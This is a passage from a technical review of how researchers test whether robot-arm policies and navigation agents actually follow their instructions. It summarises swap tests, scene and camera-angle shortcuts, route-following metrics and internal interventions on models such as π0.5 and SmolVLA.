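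A drop in score when the goal is removed can show that a model depends on its goal, but not that it obeys it. On RoboFollow, π0.5's average intent score fell from 55.7% to 12.3% without an instruction, so it depends heavily on the instruction. But in scenes about colour, size and shape, its intent score with an instruction was 100.0% for familiar requests and 32.4% for new combinations of familiar attributes in the same layout.

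### Changing the goal, the cues or the scene

The most direct test of obedience is to swap in another feasible goal, as in the worked example. Fang and colleagues' LIBERO-CF benchmark applies this test to LIBERO scenes. Jiang, Cao and colleagues change only the object to pick up and keep the starting scene, the type of movement and the destination the same, so a failure is unlikely to mean that the robot lacked a skill the new task required.

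The tester still has to check that the new task is possible. Chen and colleagues wrote a script that read the target object from the instruction, then picked it up and placed it using the objects' true positions. The script completed 90 of 100 episodes of the Object tasks. π0.5 scored 11.0% on the same tasks, so most of its failures can't be due to impossible requests.

Chen and colleagues also found a much more basic problem in the released code for LIBERO-PRO. The code took the instruction from the file's name instead of its contents, so it gave the policy the original instruction but scored it on the new task. A policy that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed. The maintainers have acknowledged the error, and Chen and colleagues corrected it before running their own tests.

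This error may have affected published comparisons. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded 1% of the time when the instruction named a different object in Spatial scenes. Using the corrected code, Chen and colleagues measured 53.0% for changed instructions on the same suite. Other differences between the tests could explain the gap, but the 1% figure is weak evidence of disobedience until someone confirms which instruction the robot received.

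If a robot fails a swap test by doing the usual task, something in the scene is prompting it, but the test doesn't identify what. Pairing each goal with a cue that accompanied a different goal in training can identify the cue responsible. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, then gave each instruction with the other task's angle. A policy that follows language does the task in the instruction, while one that relies on the angle does the task filmed from that angle in training. Their shortcut rate is the percentage of these crossed episodes in which the policy does the task that matches the angle.

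Gerigk and colleagues planted the cue themselves, so they know what a policy is responding to when it takes the shortcut. They found that SmolVLA never took the shortcut, but some versions of it built on other image-and-text models did, even with the same training data. The test requires training new models, so it shows what a type of model tends to learn from a planted cue, not which cues a released robot already relies on. A low shortcut rate also doesn't prove obedience, since a policy that does neither task has a shortcut rate of zero.

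Moving the target while keeping the goal fixed tests whether the agent combines the goal with what it sees. A small move is a weak test of whether a robot is looking for the named object, because the robot can adjust by correcting its usual movement as it gets close. When Chen and colleagues moved the target 10 cm, π0.5 followed it correctly or nearly so in 25 of 30 episodes. When they swapped the target with another object, π0.5 did so in only 3 of 30.

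A robot that goes back to the target's old place may be using either a scene shortcut or an instruction shortcut. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by requesting an object that isn't where the robot learned to find it, in a scene that has a different usual task. Suppose the usual task at one table is to lift the bowl on the left. The robot learned to lift the plate at another table, where it was always on the right. Now the plate is at the back of the first table, and someone asks for it. An obedient robot would go to the back. Going left indicates a scene shortcut, and going right indicates an instruction shortcut.

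For some instructions, though, the movement should stay the same when the scene changes. *LA4VLA* (2026) uses short commands such as moving an object to the left, keeps the command fixed, and removes the image or replaces it with one that doesn't match. The correct direction stays the same, so a change of direction suggests that the policy is following the image instead of the command. For "lift the plate", however, the correct direction depends on where the plate is, so a tester has to work out whether the correct action will change before changing the scene.

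### Intervening inside the network

A tester can also change the goal's signal after it has entered the network. Wulff and Cangelosi do this with activation patching. They run the network with the normal instruction and save its internal activity, then run it again with a corrupted instruction. They then repeat the corrupted run but replace one layer's activity with the saved version. If the predicted movement gets closer to the one in the original demonstration, that layer carries information from the instruction that affects the action.

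Activation patching can show whether language affects the action and where in the network it does so. Wulff and Cangelosi point out that it can't show whether the model interprets the language correctly. Patching would probably have large effects on the second agent in the worked example, because its behaviour depends heavily on the request.

Replacing the signal over a whole episode makes its effect easier to see. At every step, Chen and colleagues replaced the internal state that π0.5 uses to choose its movements with one computed from a different task's instruction and opening image. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 episodes, and in none of 200 when they left the original task's state in place. It never completed the other task, perhaps because the substitution also prevented it from using the current camera image. Because they replaced the image along with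 the instruction, the experiment doesn't isolate the instruction's effect.

Masking is more selective than changing the inputs, because it leaves them intact and only blocks information from passing from one part of the network to another. Zhang and colleagues used it to separate two routes by which the instruction affects π0.5's movements. Changing the instruction alone can measure only their combined effect.

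Decoding the goal from the network's activity is much weaker evidence of control, because it doesn't change anything. Jiang, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the requested object from π0.5's internal activity. The classifiers were almost always right, even though the robot rarely went to the newly requested object when the request changed. They used activity at the positions of the instruction's words, which the word "plate" would be expected to affect. Their accuracy shows that the information is available there, but the part of the network that produces the movements may use little or none of it.

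## Navigation agents and their route instructions

Researchers ran some of these tests on navigation agents years before they ran them on robot arms. In 2019, several groups found that agents could ignore some or all of their directions and score about as well as agents that used them. This is surprising because the view from a hallway doesn't reveal which room the user has in mind.

### The Room-to-Room task

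*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Room-to-Room, the benchmark that most of this work uses. It is built from panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings, taken at points about 2.25 m apart. An agent stands at one of these points, sees part of the photograph, and can turn, move to a neighbouring point or stop. Its goal input is a written instruction, for example to go up the stairs, turn right, pass the bathroom and stop by the bed.

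To create the tasks, Anderson and colleagues picked pairs of start and goal points, mostly in different rooms, and computed the shortest path between them. They kept paths that were at least 5 m long and took four to six moves. Paid workers then wrote three instructions for each of the 7,189 paths.

An agent succeeds if it stops within 3 m of the goal, whatever route it took. The main test uses buildings that were not in the training data. People succeeded 86.4% of the time. An agent that picked a random direction and moved forward five times succeeded 16.3% of the time in one set of new buildings, because every goal is roughly five moves away.

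### Agents retrained without instructions

Thomason and colleagues retrained the original Room-to-Room agent with some inputs replaced by zeros. Every version still had access to its previous action and the possible moves. The table shows success rates in buildings from the training data ("familiar") and in new ones, under two training methods.

| Agent | Teacher forcing, familiar | Teacher forcing, new | Student forcing, familiar | Student forcing, new |
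|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 27.1% | 19.6% | 38.6% | 21.8% |
| No instruction | 21.2% | 16.6% | 30.6% | 13.3% |
| No images | 23.0% | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| Neither | 18.5% | 17.1% | 4.1% | 3.2% |

In teacher forcing, the agent predicts an action at each training step but always takes the correct one, so it only sees places on the correct route. In student forcing, it takes an action sampled from its own predictions. When it goes wrong, it learns to predict the next step of the shortest path from its current location.

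In new buildings, access to the instruction improved performance by 3.0 percentage points under teacher forcing and 8.5 under student forcing. The gap was larger under student forcing partly because the full agent did better and partly because the agent without instructions did worse. Thomason and colleagues suggest that more exploration and longer training helped the full agent connect words with images. Student forcing probably also makes the previous action less useful for choosing the next one. Under teacher forcing, the previous action is always correct, and correct actions follow simple patterns, such as not turning left straight after turning right. An agent that has just taken a wrong turn needs to know where it was meant to go, which it can't infer from its last action.

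In new buildings, the agent without instructions did no better than the random walk, so these results don't support the common conclusion that navigation agents don't need their instructions. The full agent got very little out of its instructions there, and under teacher forcing it did worse than the agent that couldn't see. In familiar buildings, the agent without instructions succeeded 30.6% of the time under student forcing, about twice as often as the random walk, presumably because it had learned where routes in those buildings tend to lead.

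Thomason and colleagues ran the same test on embodied question answering, in which an agent has to find an object before answering a question about it, such as the colour of a bathtub. Starting 30 actions away, the agent that never saw the question ended 4.11 m from the object on average, and the full agent 4.17 m. Seeing the question made almost no difference, though it should have helped a lot. In another task, the agent had to approach a fridge, a microwave or a garbage can, whichever the question named. In familiar rooms, the full agent succeeded 77.7% of the time and the agent without the question 35.6%, close to the one in three that a perfect navigator would achieve by guessing the target. The question mattered much more in this task, where the same room came with several possible targets.

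Outdoor agents could also manage without directions if they had another helpful input. *Learning To Follow Directions in Street View* (2019) describes an agent that received no instructions but had a signal tied to the waypoints along its route. It did as well as agents given the directions on some tasks, but it failed without the signal.

The fixed points in Room-to-Room might make guessing easy, since an agent can't bump into furniture or stop halfway through a door. In *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) moved the task into continuous 3D models of the same buildings. Their agents move 25 cm or turn 15 degrees at a time, so an average route takes about 56 actions. Random movement and a simple forward walk succeeded only about 3% of the time in new buildings. But an agent trained without instructions succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 20% for the same agent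 with instructions.

The 17% result is better evidence of a shortcut than the Room-to-Room result because it is far above chance. The agent had apparently learned how routes in these buildings usually go. However, Krantz and colleagues used their simplest model for this comparison. Their best agent reached 32%, but its better training method and additional data might also have helped an agent without instructions.

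### Reaching the goal by another route

An agent can also use only the end of its instruction. Room-to-Room doesn't penalise this, because it scores only where the agent stops.

Zhou, Liu and Mu (2021), in *Rethinking the Spatial Route Prior in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, show how much a map simplifies the task. A typical starting point has between 283 and 4,750 possible paths of four to six moves. Because every correct path is a shortest path, an agent with a map only has to choose a destination, and a building has 117 points on average. Choosing among 117 points takes at most about 6.9 bits of information, and the instruction has an average of 29 words in which to provide it. The instruction's description of the route is useful to such an agent only as further evidence about the destination.

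One agent explores part of the building, compares the instruction with the shortest path to each point it has found, and goes to the point whose path matches best. After exploring about 40 points, it succeeded 73% of the time in new buildings, as often as the best earlier agents that explored first.

*Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes et al., 2019) introduced Room-for-Room (R4R), a dataset in which the route matters. It joins pairs of Room-to-Room paths, along with their instructions, where one path ends near the start of the other. The described route is about 20 m long on average, but the goal is only about 10 m from the start. Under SPL, a common score that rewards reaching the goal by a short path, an agent that ignores the route and heads straight for the goal gets full marks, while one that follows a typical R4R route perfectly gets only about half.

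Their own score, Coverage weighted by Length Score (CLS), compares the whole path with the described route. It has two parts. Coverage is the average, over all points r on the described route, of

exp(−d(r, P) / D)

where d(r, P) is the distance from r to the nearest point on the agent's path P, and D is a fixed distance. A point that the agent passes through counts as 1, and a point at distance D counts as about 0.37. The length score then checks whether the agent walked a sensible distance for the coverage it achieved. If E is the coverage times the length of the described route, and L is the distance the agent walked, the length score is

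E / (E + |E − L|)

CLS is the product of coverage and the length score. Suppose the route is 20 m long and the agent's coverage is 0.5, so E is 10 m. If the agent walked 10 m, its length score is 1 and its CLS is 0.5. If it walked 20 m, its length score is 0.5 and its CLS is 0.25. In an example from Jain and colleagues, an agent that goes straight to the goal scores 1.0 on SPL and 0.23 on CLS, while one that stays close to the route scores 0.17 on SPL and 0.87 on CLS.

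One agent was trained with rewards for reaching the goal and another for CLS. Both were then tested in new buildings, with the full instruction and with only its last five tokens (roughly, words).

| Agent | CLS (%), full instruction | CLS (%), last five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for reaching the goal | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| Rewarded for following the route | 34.6 | 25.3 |

The first agent followed the route equally badly either way, so it seems not to have used most of the instruction. It may still have used the last few words, which usually describe where to stop. The second agent clearly used more of the instruction. But even with five tokens, it scored 4.9 points above the first agent, about a third of its total advantage. That part probably came from a tendency to take longer, less direct paths, not from reading the route.

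Whether an agent disobeys by taking another route depends on what the user wanted. Anderson and colleagues left the route out of their score because many instructions don't specify one, and they told the workers who wrote the directions that these only had to get the robot to the goal. A different route is fine for those instructions. Jain and colleagues reply that a physical robot that leaves the described route could end up somewhere unwanted or dangerous. Someone who tells a robot to go round the outside of a nursery probably cares about the route as well as the destination.

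In *BabyWalk*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2020) trained agents on R4R and tested them on longer routes, made by joining three or four Room-to-Room paths. An agent rewarded for following the route did better than one rewarded for reaching the goal, but both did much worse than an agent trained on the longer routes. Their own agent, which splits an instruction into short pieces and carries them out one at a time, did nearly as well as the agent trained on the longer routes. It generalised about equally well when they trained it only on the original Room-to-Room paths. Agents can therefore learn to follow routes from direct paths, even though those paths are a poor test of whether they do.

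### Which words the agents use

Later agents did much better than those Thomason and colleagues tested, and their scores depended more on what the instruction contained. In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021) masked particular kinds of words in the instructions given to nine trained agents at test time, and compared each result with a control in which they masked the same number of random words. The figures below are relative falls in success, so a 50% fall would take an agent from 60% to 30%.

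| Words masked | Room-to-Room (four agents) | Outdoor street navigation (three agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20–38% | 6–36% |
| Random words, same number | 8–31% | 15–55% |
| Directions | 11–23% | 45–90% |
| Random words, same number | 3–12% | 8–23% |

Masking nouns or direction words lowered indoor agents' performance more than masking random words, so these agents used both. Outdoor agents depended heavily on words like "left" and "stop", but masking every noun lowered their performance less than masking random words. Zhu, Qi and colleagues conclude that outdoor agents understand objects poorly. The comparison exaggerates this weakness, because the random words could include the direction words that these agents relied on most. Still, an agent that had properly learned to use objects named in its instructions, such as a shop, should have performed worse without the nouns than these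 agents did.

Even indoors, agents could succeed with incomplete instructions. PREVALENT, the agent that coped best with missing nouns, succeeded 57% of the time with full instructions and about 46% with every noun masked. In another test, Zhu, Qi and colleagues left the nouns in the instructions but covered the matching objects in the images. This lowered success only slightly more than covering the same number of random objects. The gap should have been larger if the agents were navigating by looking for the objects named.

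Directions also seemed to matter more when routes were less direct. The study tested two agents with the same structure but different image encoders, one on Room-to-Room and the other on Room-across-Room (RxR), which has longer and more varied routes. Masking direction words cut success by 23% on Room-to-Room and 39% on RxR. An agent may need direction words less on Room-to-Room because its routes are shortest paths, though the different encoders could also have contributed to the gap.

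### Tasks where agents need the instruction

In some tasks, an agent can do almost nothing without instructions. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of simulated household jobs, such as putting a hot slice of potato on the counter. The agent receives an overall goal and a list of steps. When given neither, it completed at most 0.2% of tasks.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the full agents failed almost as often. The best completed 4.0% of tasks in familiar rooms, and none completed more than 0.5% in new ones. Shridhar and colleagues also ran a more informative test of single steps, in which they replayed an expert's actions up to the start of a step and then let the agent take over. In new rooms, their basic agent's average score, which also penalises detours, was 45% with language and 30% without.

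The benefit of language varied a lot between steps. Scores for heating something were 88% with language and 86% without, but scores for switching something on or off were 54% with it and 4% without. In terms of the information bound, the scene already determines the goal when a robot is standing at a microwave with a potato in its hand, so the instruction adds little.

ALFRED also separates the goal from the step-by-step directions. In familiar rooms, an agent that received only the steps completed 2.7% of tasks, one that received both completed 2.1%, and one that received only the goal completed 0.1%. With rates this low the comparison is rough, but the agent relied mostly on the steps, and adding the goal didn't seem to help. Shridhar and colleagues conclude that the agent doesn't use the goal to plan.

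A more capable agent also seemed to need its instructions. *Think Hierarchically, Act Dynamically* (Yue, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on REVERIE, in which short instructions send an agent to find an object elsewhere in a building. With all inputs, the agent succeeded 50.4% of the time in new buildings. Removing language lowered success most, to 36.1%, compared with 41.3% without vision and 46.1% without the agent's history.

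That ranking is uncertain. The same results include an agent that had only vision and history, which sounds like another way of removing language, and it succeeded 43.4% of the time. By that figure, removing the instruction lowered success by 7 points instead of 14, and removing vision lowered it more. The dataset is also called Room-to-Room in the captions but REVERIE in the text. Both figures suggest that the instruction helped, but that the agent could often find its way without it.

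### Choices at a fork

By 2026, the leading navigation agents were VLAs that succeeded more than half the time on long routes in continuous environments. A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent relies more on its instructions. *NAVBIND* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by applying the swap test at the point where two routes divide.

The test cases come from pairs of routes in the same building that share a stretch and then fork. Each route's instruction was split at the fork, and the part describing the way there was joined to the rest of either instruction. One version might tell the agent to turn left and the other to carry on up the stairs. An expert's recorded actions brought the agent to the fork, so its position, view and history were the same for both instructions. In each of the 3,252 test cases, the correct actions for the two branches differ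 somewhere in the first four steps.

Sun and colleagues recorded how often the agent produced exactly the same four actions for both instructions. An obedient agent should never do this. They also measured how likely the agent was to take each branch's correct actions, by comparing the log-loss on those actions under the wrong instruction and under the right one:

d = loss under the wrong instruction − loss under the right instruction

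A positive d means the right instruction made the correct actions more likely. Because d uses natural logarithms, e^d is the factor by which each action became more likely, on average. The last column of the table gives the share of forks where d was positive for both branches. If an agent's probabilities shifted at random, this would happen at about 25% of forks.

| Agent | Success on RxR, new buildings | Same actions for both instructions | Average d | e^d | Right instruction helped on both branches |
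|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1% | 85.8% | 0.013 | 1.01 | 29.2% |
| StreamVLN | 54.4% | 32.4% | 0.836 | 2.31 | 80.4% |
| JanusVLN | 51.4% | 30.8% | 0.364 | 1.44 | 72.9% |
| FutureNav | 54.5% | 25.5% | 0.441 | 1.55 | 70.6% |

Uni-NaVid had the highest success rate, but which branch the instruction described had almost no effect on its actions. The right instruction made its correct actions only about 1% more likely. It produced different actions at 14% of the forks, but it chooses actions partly at random, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

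Uni-NaVid probably makes some use of the instruction, since routes in RxR are long and indirect and it seems unlikely that an agent could finish 56% of them without it. The test covers only four actions, which could be too few for an agent that responds late. Joining halves of two instructions can also produce awkward or ambiguous text. But the other three agents were given the same texts and responded much more, so these problems can't explain all of the difference.

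FutureNav and StreamVLN show why goal sensitivity and obedience need separate measures. FutureNav changed its actions more often than StreamVLN when the instruction changed, but its changes favoured the correct branch less. The comparison is imperfect because StreamVLN plans several actions from one view, while FutureNav looks again after each action. The four agents show that one agent can have a higher success rate than another and still respond less to its instructions, but they are too few to establish how success and obedience are related in general.

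Sun and colleagues also tried the reverse test. They brought the agent to the fork along the other route and changed the description of the way there to match, but kept the remaining instruction and the correct actions the same. The agent should therefore do the same thing both times. StreamVLN did so in 51% of cases, FutureNav in 28% and JanusVLN in 25%, so the route an agent had taken to the fork often changed what it did next.

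StreamVLN responded best when the choice was between left and right. It gave the same actions for both instructions at 27% of those forks, compared with 37% when the choice was between left and straight on. It was slightly less responsive when the instructions included a long text about the completed part of the route, giving the same actions 36% of the time, compared with 31% when that text was short.

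Its losses also suggest that it had partly memorised which instructions went with which routes. In training buildings, its loss on the correct actions was 0.134 higher for recombined instructions than for the originals. In new buildings, where it couldn't have memorised the pairing, the difference was 0.061. Awkward joins between the two halves of the recombined instructions might explain that 0.061, but they should raise the loss equally in both places, so the additional 0.073 in training buildings seems to come from memorising the training routes.

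## Robots that do the scene's usual task whatever they are told

A robot arm at a familiar table often has a usual task it can default to, unlike a navigation agent in a new building, because everyone who recorded demonstrations at that table performed the same task.

Fang and colleagues removed the instruction at test time from ordinary LIBERO tasks to see how well three VLAs could do them from the familiar scene alone. The table shows success rates.

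| Model | With instruction, average | Without: Spatial | Without: Object | Without: Goal | Without: Long | Without: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% |

All three needed the instruction on Goal, where ten tasks share a scene. On the other suites, OpenVLA-OFT lost fairly little without it. The exact figures depend on the set-up. With a blank prompt, Grant and colleagues measured 58.0% for OpenVLA-OFT on Spatial, rather than 83.2%. But they found that it handled blank prompts better than π0.5 on every suite where they tested both.

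π0 looks the least prone to the scene shortcut on this test, but a low score could also mean that the robot handles an empty input badly, as may have happened with SmolVLA.

### Asking for something else in a familiar scene

Fang and colleagues' LIBERO-CF benchmark keeps the LIBERO scenes but changes the robot's tasks in four suites. In CF-Spatial (15 tasks), the targets are objects that were only part of the background in training. In CF-Object (10 tasks), the target is a different object from the usual one. CF-Long (10 tasks) has tasks with several stages and new targets. In CF-OOD (15 tasks), the targets are objects that were missing from the robot's LIBERO training. Fang and colleagues ran 50 episodes per task and averaged the results across the four suites. They also tested X-VLA, a smaller model with 0.9 billion parameters.

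| Model | Touched named object | Touched usual object | Completed the request | Completed the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

All four models completed the usual task far more often than the requested one. π0 no longer looks resistant to the shortcut, since it did the usual task in 45.0% of episodes. The next table compares how often each model completed the usual task in the Object scenes in the two experiments.

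| Model | Told to do it | Told nothing | Told to use another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.4% | 98.2% | 97.6% |
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 56.6% | 66.8% |
| π0 | 98.8% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

The instruction made almost no difference to OpenVLA-OFT. π0 and π0.5 did the usual task more often when told to do something else than when given no instruction. An obedient robot would do it less often when told to do something else, because the usual task is a reasonable guess only when there is no instruction. The missing instruction probably disrupted these two models for some other reason, so the blank test underestimated how strongly the scene influences their behavior.

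These averages combine suites with very different results. In CF-Long, X-VLA completed 47.6% of the requests and did the usual task in 9.1% of episodes. In CF-Object, it completed none of the requests and did the usual task in 50.2% of episodes. π0.5 touched the named object in 51.6% of episodes in CF-Long and 11.4% in CF-Object. A model's average rate is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a particular scene. Not every failure is a scene shortcut, since Zhang and colleagues found that some models follow the instruction to a familiar but wrong place.

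Fang and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a physical arm, after training it on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and a single demonstration of each alternative. In a scene with three drinks cans of the same shape, the usual task was to pick up the Coke. When asked for the Sprite or the Fanta, the robot went for the correct can in 19 of 20 trials. In another scene, the usual task was to pick up the middle one of three identical cups. When asked for the left or right cup, the robot picked up the middle one in 15 of 20 trials. It evidently followed drink names much better than positions, perhaps because its pretraining had covered the names more thoroughly.

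The usual task can also be a sequence. A robot trained to put first an apple and then a banana on a tray often started with the apple when told to start with the banana. When told to move only the apple, it frequently went on to move the banana.

### Taking away the usual object

A robot might fail on these requests because it can't recognise the named object or hasn't learned to handle it. Fang and colleagues removed the usual object from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the instructions to see how much that object had contributed to the failures.

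| Model | Touched named object: before | After removal | Completed the request: before | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% | 31.9% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% | 92.7% | 34.4% | 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% | 68.5% | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

Average success doubled with the same robots and instructions. So in many of the earlier failures, the robots could do what the user asked, but did something else when their usual object was in view.

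The improvement doesn't prove that the robots followed the instruction once the usual object was gone. With fewer objects on the table, a robot that reaches for whatever is left will touch the named one more often by chance. A less cluttered table may also be easier to work at. A useful control would blank the instruction in the reduced scene, or name a third object, and count how often the robot still went to the object originally named. OpenVLA-OFT, at least, still mostly failed to follow the instruction, touching the named object in less than a third of episodes even without its usual one.

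### Reworded, changed and meaningless instructions

In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues compared the effects of rewording the instruction and changing the task, with 50 episodes per task. They tested π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA, the model from which OpenVLA-OFT was developed. Across models and suites, average success ranged from 82% to 98% with reworded instructions but was close to zero with changed tasks. When the task was to push a plate to the front of the stove, for example, OpenVLA succeeded 100% of the time with reworded instructions, π0 94% and π0.5 98%, but none of them ever completed the changed version.

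These near-zero scores may be weak evidence about obedience. Chen, Hou and colleagues found that the released code mistakenly gave the robot the original instruction. The changed tasks also used new sets of objects, so the instruction wasn't the only difference. With the corrected code, π0.5 completed about half of the changed tasks on Spatial but far fewer on Object.

Zhou and colleagues also tried meaningless instructions on one task from the Object suite, putting salad dressing in a basket. The robot made the same movements when the instruction was "xxx" or a string of random letters, and when the instruction was normal but a can of alphabet soup had replaced the dressing. The result with meaningless instructions is weaker evidence than a counterfactual test, because doing the usual task is a sensible response to "xxx". The soup result is more worrying, since the robot picked up something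 that didn't match the request.

Text can have a large effect even on a robot that seems to ignore its instruction. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs with disturbed inputs, including instructions with distracting text. With the distracting text, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4% of its normal success, though it kept about two thirds with other disturbances to the instruction, such as typing errors. One other model also collapsed, and the remaining five kept roughly 60% to 73%. OpenVLA-OFT's failure is surprising because it manages most LIBERO tasks with no instruction at all. The words clearly reach the part of the model that produces movements and can stop the robot from working, but they rarely redirect it to another object.

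### When the camera angle gives away the task

In an ordinary LIBERO scene, anything from the furniture to the lighting could prompt the usual task. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied one cue at a time in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They suspected that large robot datasets encourage shortcuts because these datasets combine collections that different teams recorded separately. Open X-Embodiment contains over a million episodes, and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks they counted in it appeared in more than one collection. The look of a scene is therefore a good clue to which tasks to expect. When they told three policies trained on this dataset to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a can of Coke, a task from a different collection.

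For their controlled experiments, Xing and colleagues used LIBERO's Spatial tasks, each of which starts with the bowl in a different place. They removed the second bowl, split the tasks into two groups and filmed each group from its own range of camera angles. Then they tested the robot on each group's tasks from the other group's angles. A robot that relies on the camera angle will reach for the place where the bowl was during training in scenes filmed from that angle.

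Since only one bowl was left, a robot could pass this test without using the instruction, by going to the bowl it could see. A robot that fails because of the angle is ignoring the bowl's visible position as well as the instruction.

The experiments covered π0, a smaller VLA called MiniVLA, and a vision-only policy trained without instructions. When each group had little variety and the groups' angles were far apart, the policies relied entirely on the shortcut and never succeeded in the crossed tests. More variety within the groups, or a smaller gap between them, generally weakened the shortcut. The policies stopped reaching for the wrong place before they learned to complete the right task. More bowl positions didn't help the vision-only policy, which had no instruction to indicate which features of the scene mattered.

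Xing and colleagues explain the benefit of variety with normalised mutual information, which measures how closely the task u and the camera angle v go together:

2 I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v))

For two equally large groups that share no tasks and no angles, with task and angle independent inside each group, this equals

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies of the tasks and of the angles in both groups. With one task and one angle per group, C is 0 and the measure is 1, its maximum. With four equally likely tasks and four equally likely angles per group, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the measure falls to a third.

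The formula treats extra tasks and extra angles alike, but they change the training problem differently. With four tasks per group, the angle leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the task, which the robot must resolve using something other than the angle. With one task per group, the angle determines the task no matter how many angles there are, so H(g | s) stays at 0 and the robot can still ignore the instruction without increasing its training loss. Extra angles still helped in the experiments, perhaps because they make the cue harder to learn or the crossed test less unfamiliar.

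Adding viewpoints can also reduce success. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, MiniVLA's success rate in the crossed tests fell to zero.

A test on a physical arm depended more directly on the instruction. A tissue bag and a snack bag were always on the table, but π0 was trained on demonstrations with the tissue bag filmed only from the left camera and demonstrations with the snack bag filmed only from the right. With the cameras swapped, it succeeded 20% of the time and scored 0.6 for shortcut use, on a scale where 0 means none. After Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, success rose to 75% and the shortcut score fell to 0.

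The new demonstrations never showed the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. But each camera view was now paired with two possible tasks, so the robot needed the instruction to choose between them. It then used the instruction in combinations of camera and bag it had never practised.

### The same data with a different model

Gerigk and colleagues tested whether the shortcut depends only on the data by training seven models on the same data. In their crossed test of task and camera angle, they made the difference between the two angles small, medium or large. The models were π0, π0.5, SmolVLA and four variants of SmolVLA. One variant started without SmolVLA's pretraining on robot movements, and the other three used a different image-and-text model.

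SmolVLA took no shortcuts at any of the three differences in angle, while π0 and π0.5 did. Gerigk and colleagues then repeated the test at the large difference, with three training runs per model. They counted a shortcut when the gripper first closed nearer to the place that matched the camera angle.

| Model | Success, trained pairings | Success, crossed pairings | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
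| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA without movement pretraining | 34% | 4% | 17% |
| SmolVLA with an earlier image-and-text model | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |

The camera angle always identified the task, so the instruction was equally redundant for every model, but SmolVLA did not learn the shortcut. Redundant data makes the shortcut possible, as the information bound implies, but whether training produces it also depends on the model.

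SmolVLA still succeeded in only 10% of the crossed episodes. It avoided the wrong task but usually failed to complete the right one, probably because the new camera angle disrupted its movements.

It could also fall for a stronger cue. On a physical arm, Gerigk and colleagues paired a green cup with one target and a purple cup with the other, and SmolVLA took no shortcuts. When they also put a blue towel in the background for one of the tasks, its shortcut rate rose to 27.5%. For the variant with the earlier image-and-text model, the towel raised the rate from 17.5% to 100%. (These figures come from one training run each.)

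SmolVLA does not always need its instruction either. The version trained on LIBERO failed completely without a prompt, but Grant and colleagues also tested a version trained on MetaWorld, another set of simulated tasks. On MetaWorld's easy tasks, this version succeeded 82.0% of the time without a prompt and 85.0% with one.

It isn't clear which property of a model protects it from taking the shortcut. Size doesn't, since SmolVLA is much smaller than π0. General ability doesn't seem to either, since the SmolVLA variant built on Qwen2.5-VL often took the shortcut, even though Qwen2.5-VL had the best benchmark scores of the image-and-text models that Gerigk and colleagues compared. Pretraining on robot movements helped SmolVLA. In a second simulator, where the background colour revealed the task, its shortcut rate was 0%, compared with 100% for the variant without that pretraining. But π0 and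 π0.5 also have such pretraining, and they took the shortcut every time in that simulator.

### Where the cue enters the network

To compare the models internally, Gerigk and colleagues defined an action margin. Let h(x) be the network's average final-layer activity at the positions where it computes movements, given an input x. Averaging h over the training episodes gives one reference point for each of the two trained pairings of task and angle. In a crossed episode, c_task is the reference point with the same instruction and c_cue is the one with the same camera angle. The margin compares the distances to the two:

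m(x) = (‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

The margin ranges from −1, when the activity h(x) matches the instructed task, to 1, when it matches the task that goes with the camera angle. If the reference points c_task and c_cue are 10 units apart, and h(x) is 9 units from c_task and 3 from c_cue, the margin is (9 − 3)/10 = 0.6.

Gerigk and colleagues computed the margin from the first camera images of an episode, before the robot had moved. Across the 21 combinations of model and camera difference, the margin closely tracked the shortcut rate, with a Kendall's tau of 0.83. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The evidence is somewhat weaker than 21 independent data points would provide, because five of the seven models are versions of SmolVLA and each model appears three times.

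The margin doesn't show which input is responsible, so the researchers used attention knockout. Attention lets one part of the network draw information from another, and a knockout selectively blocks it. One layer at a time, they stopped the movement positions from drawing on the image, the instruction, the robot's own state or one another, then measured the change in the margin. If blocking an input lowers the margin, that input was pushing the activity towards the shortcut.

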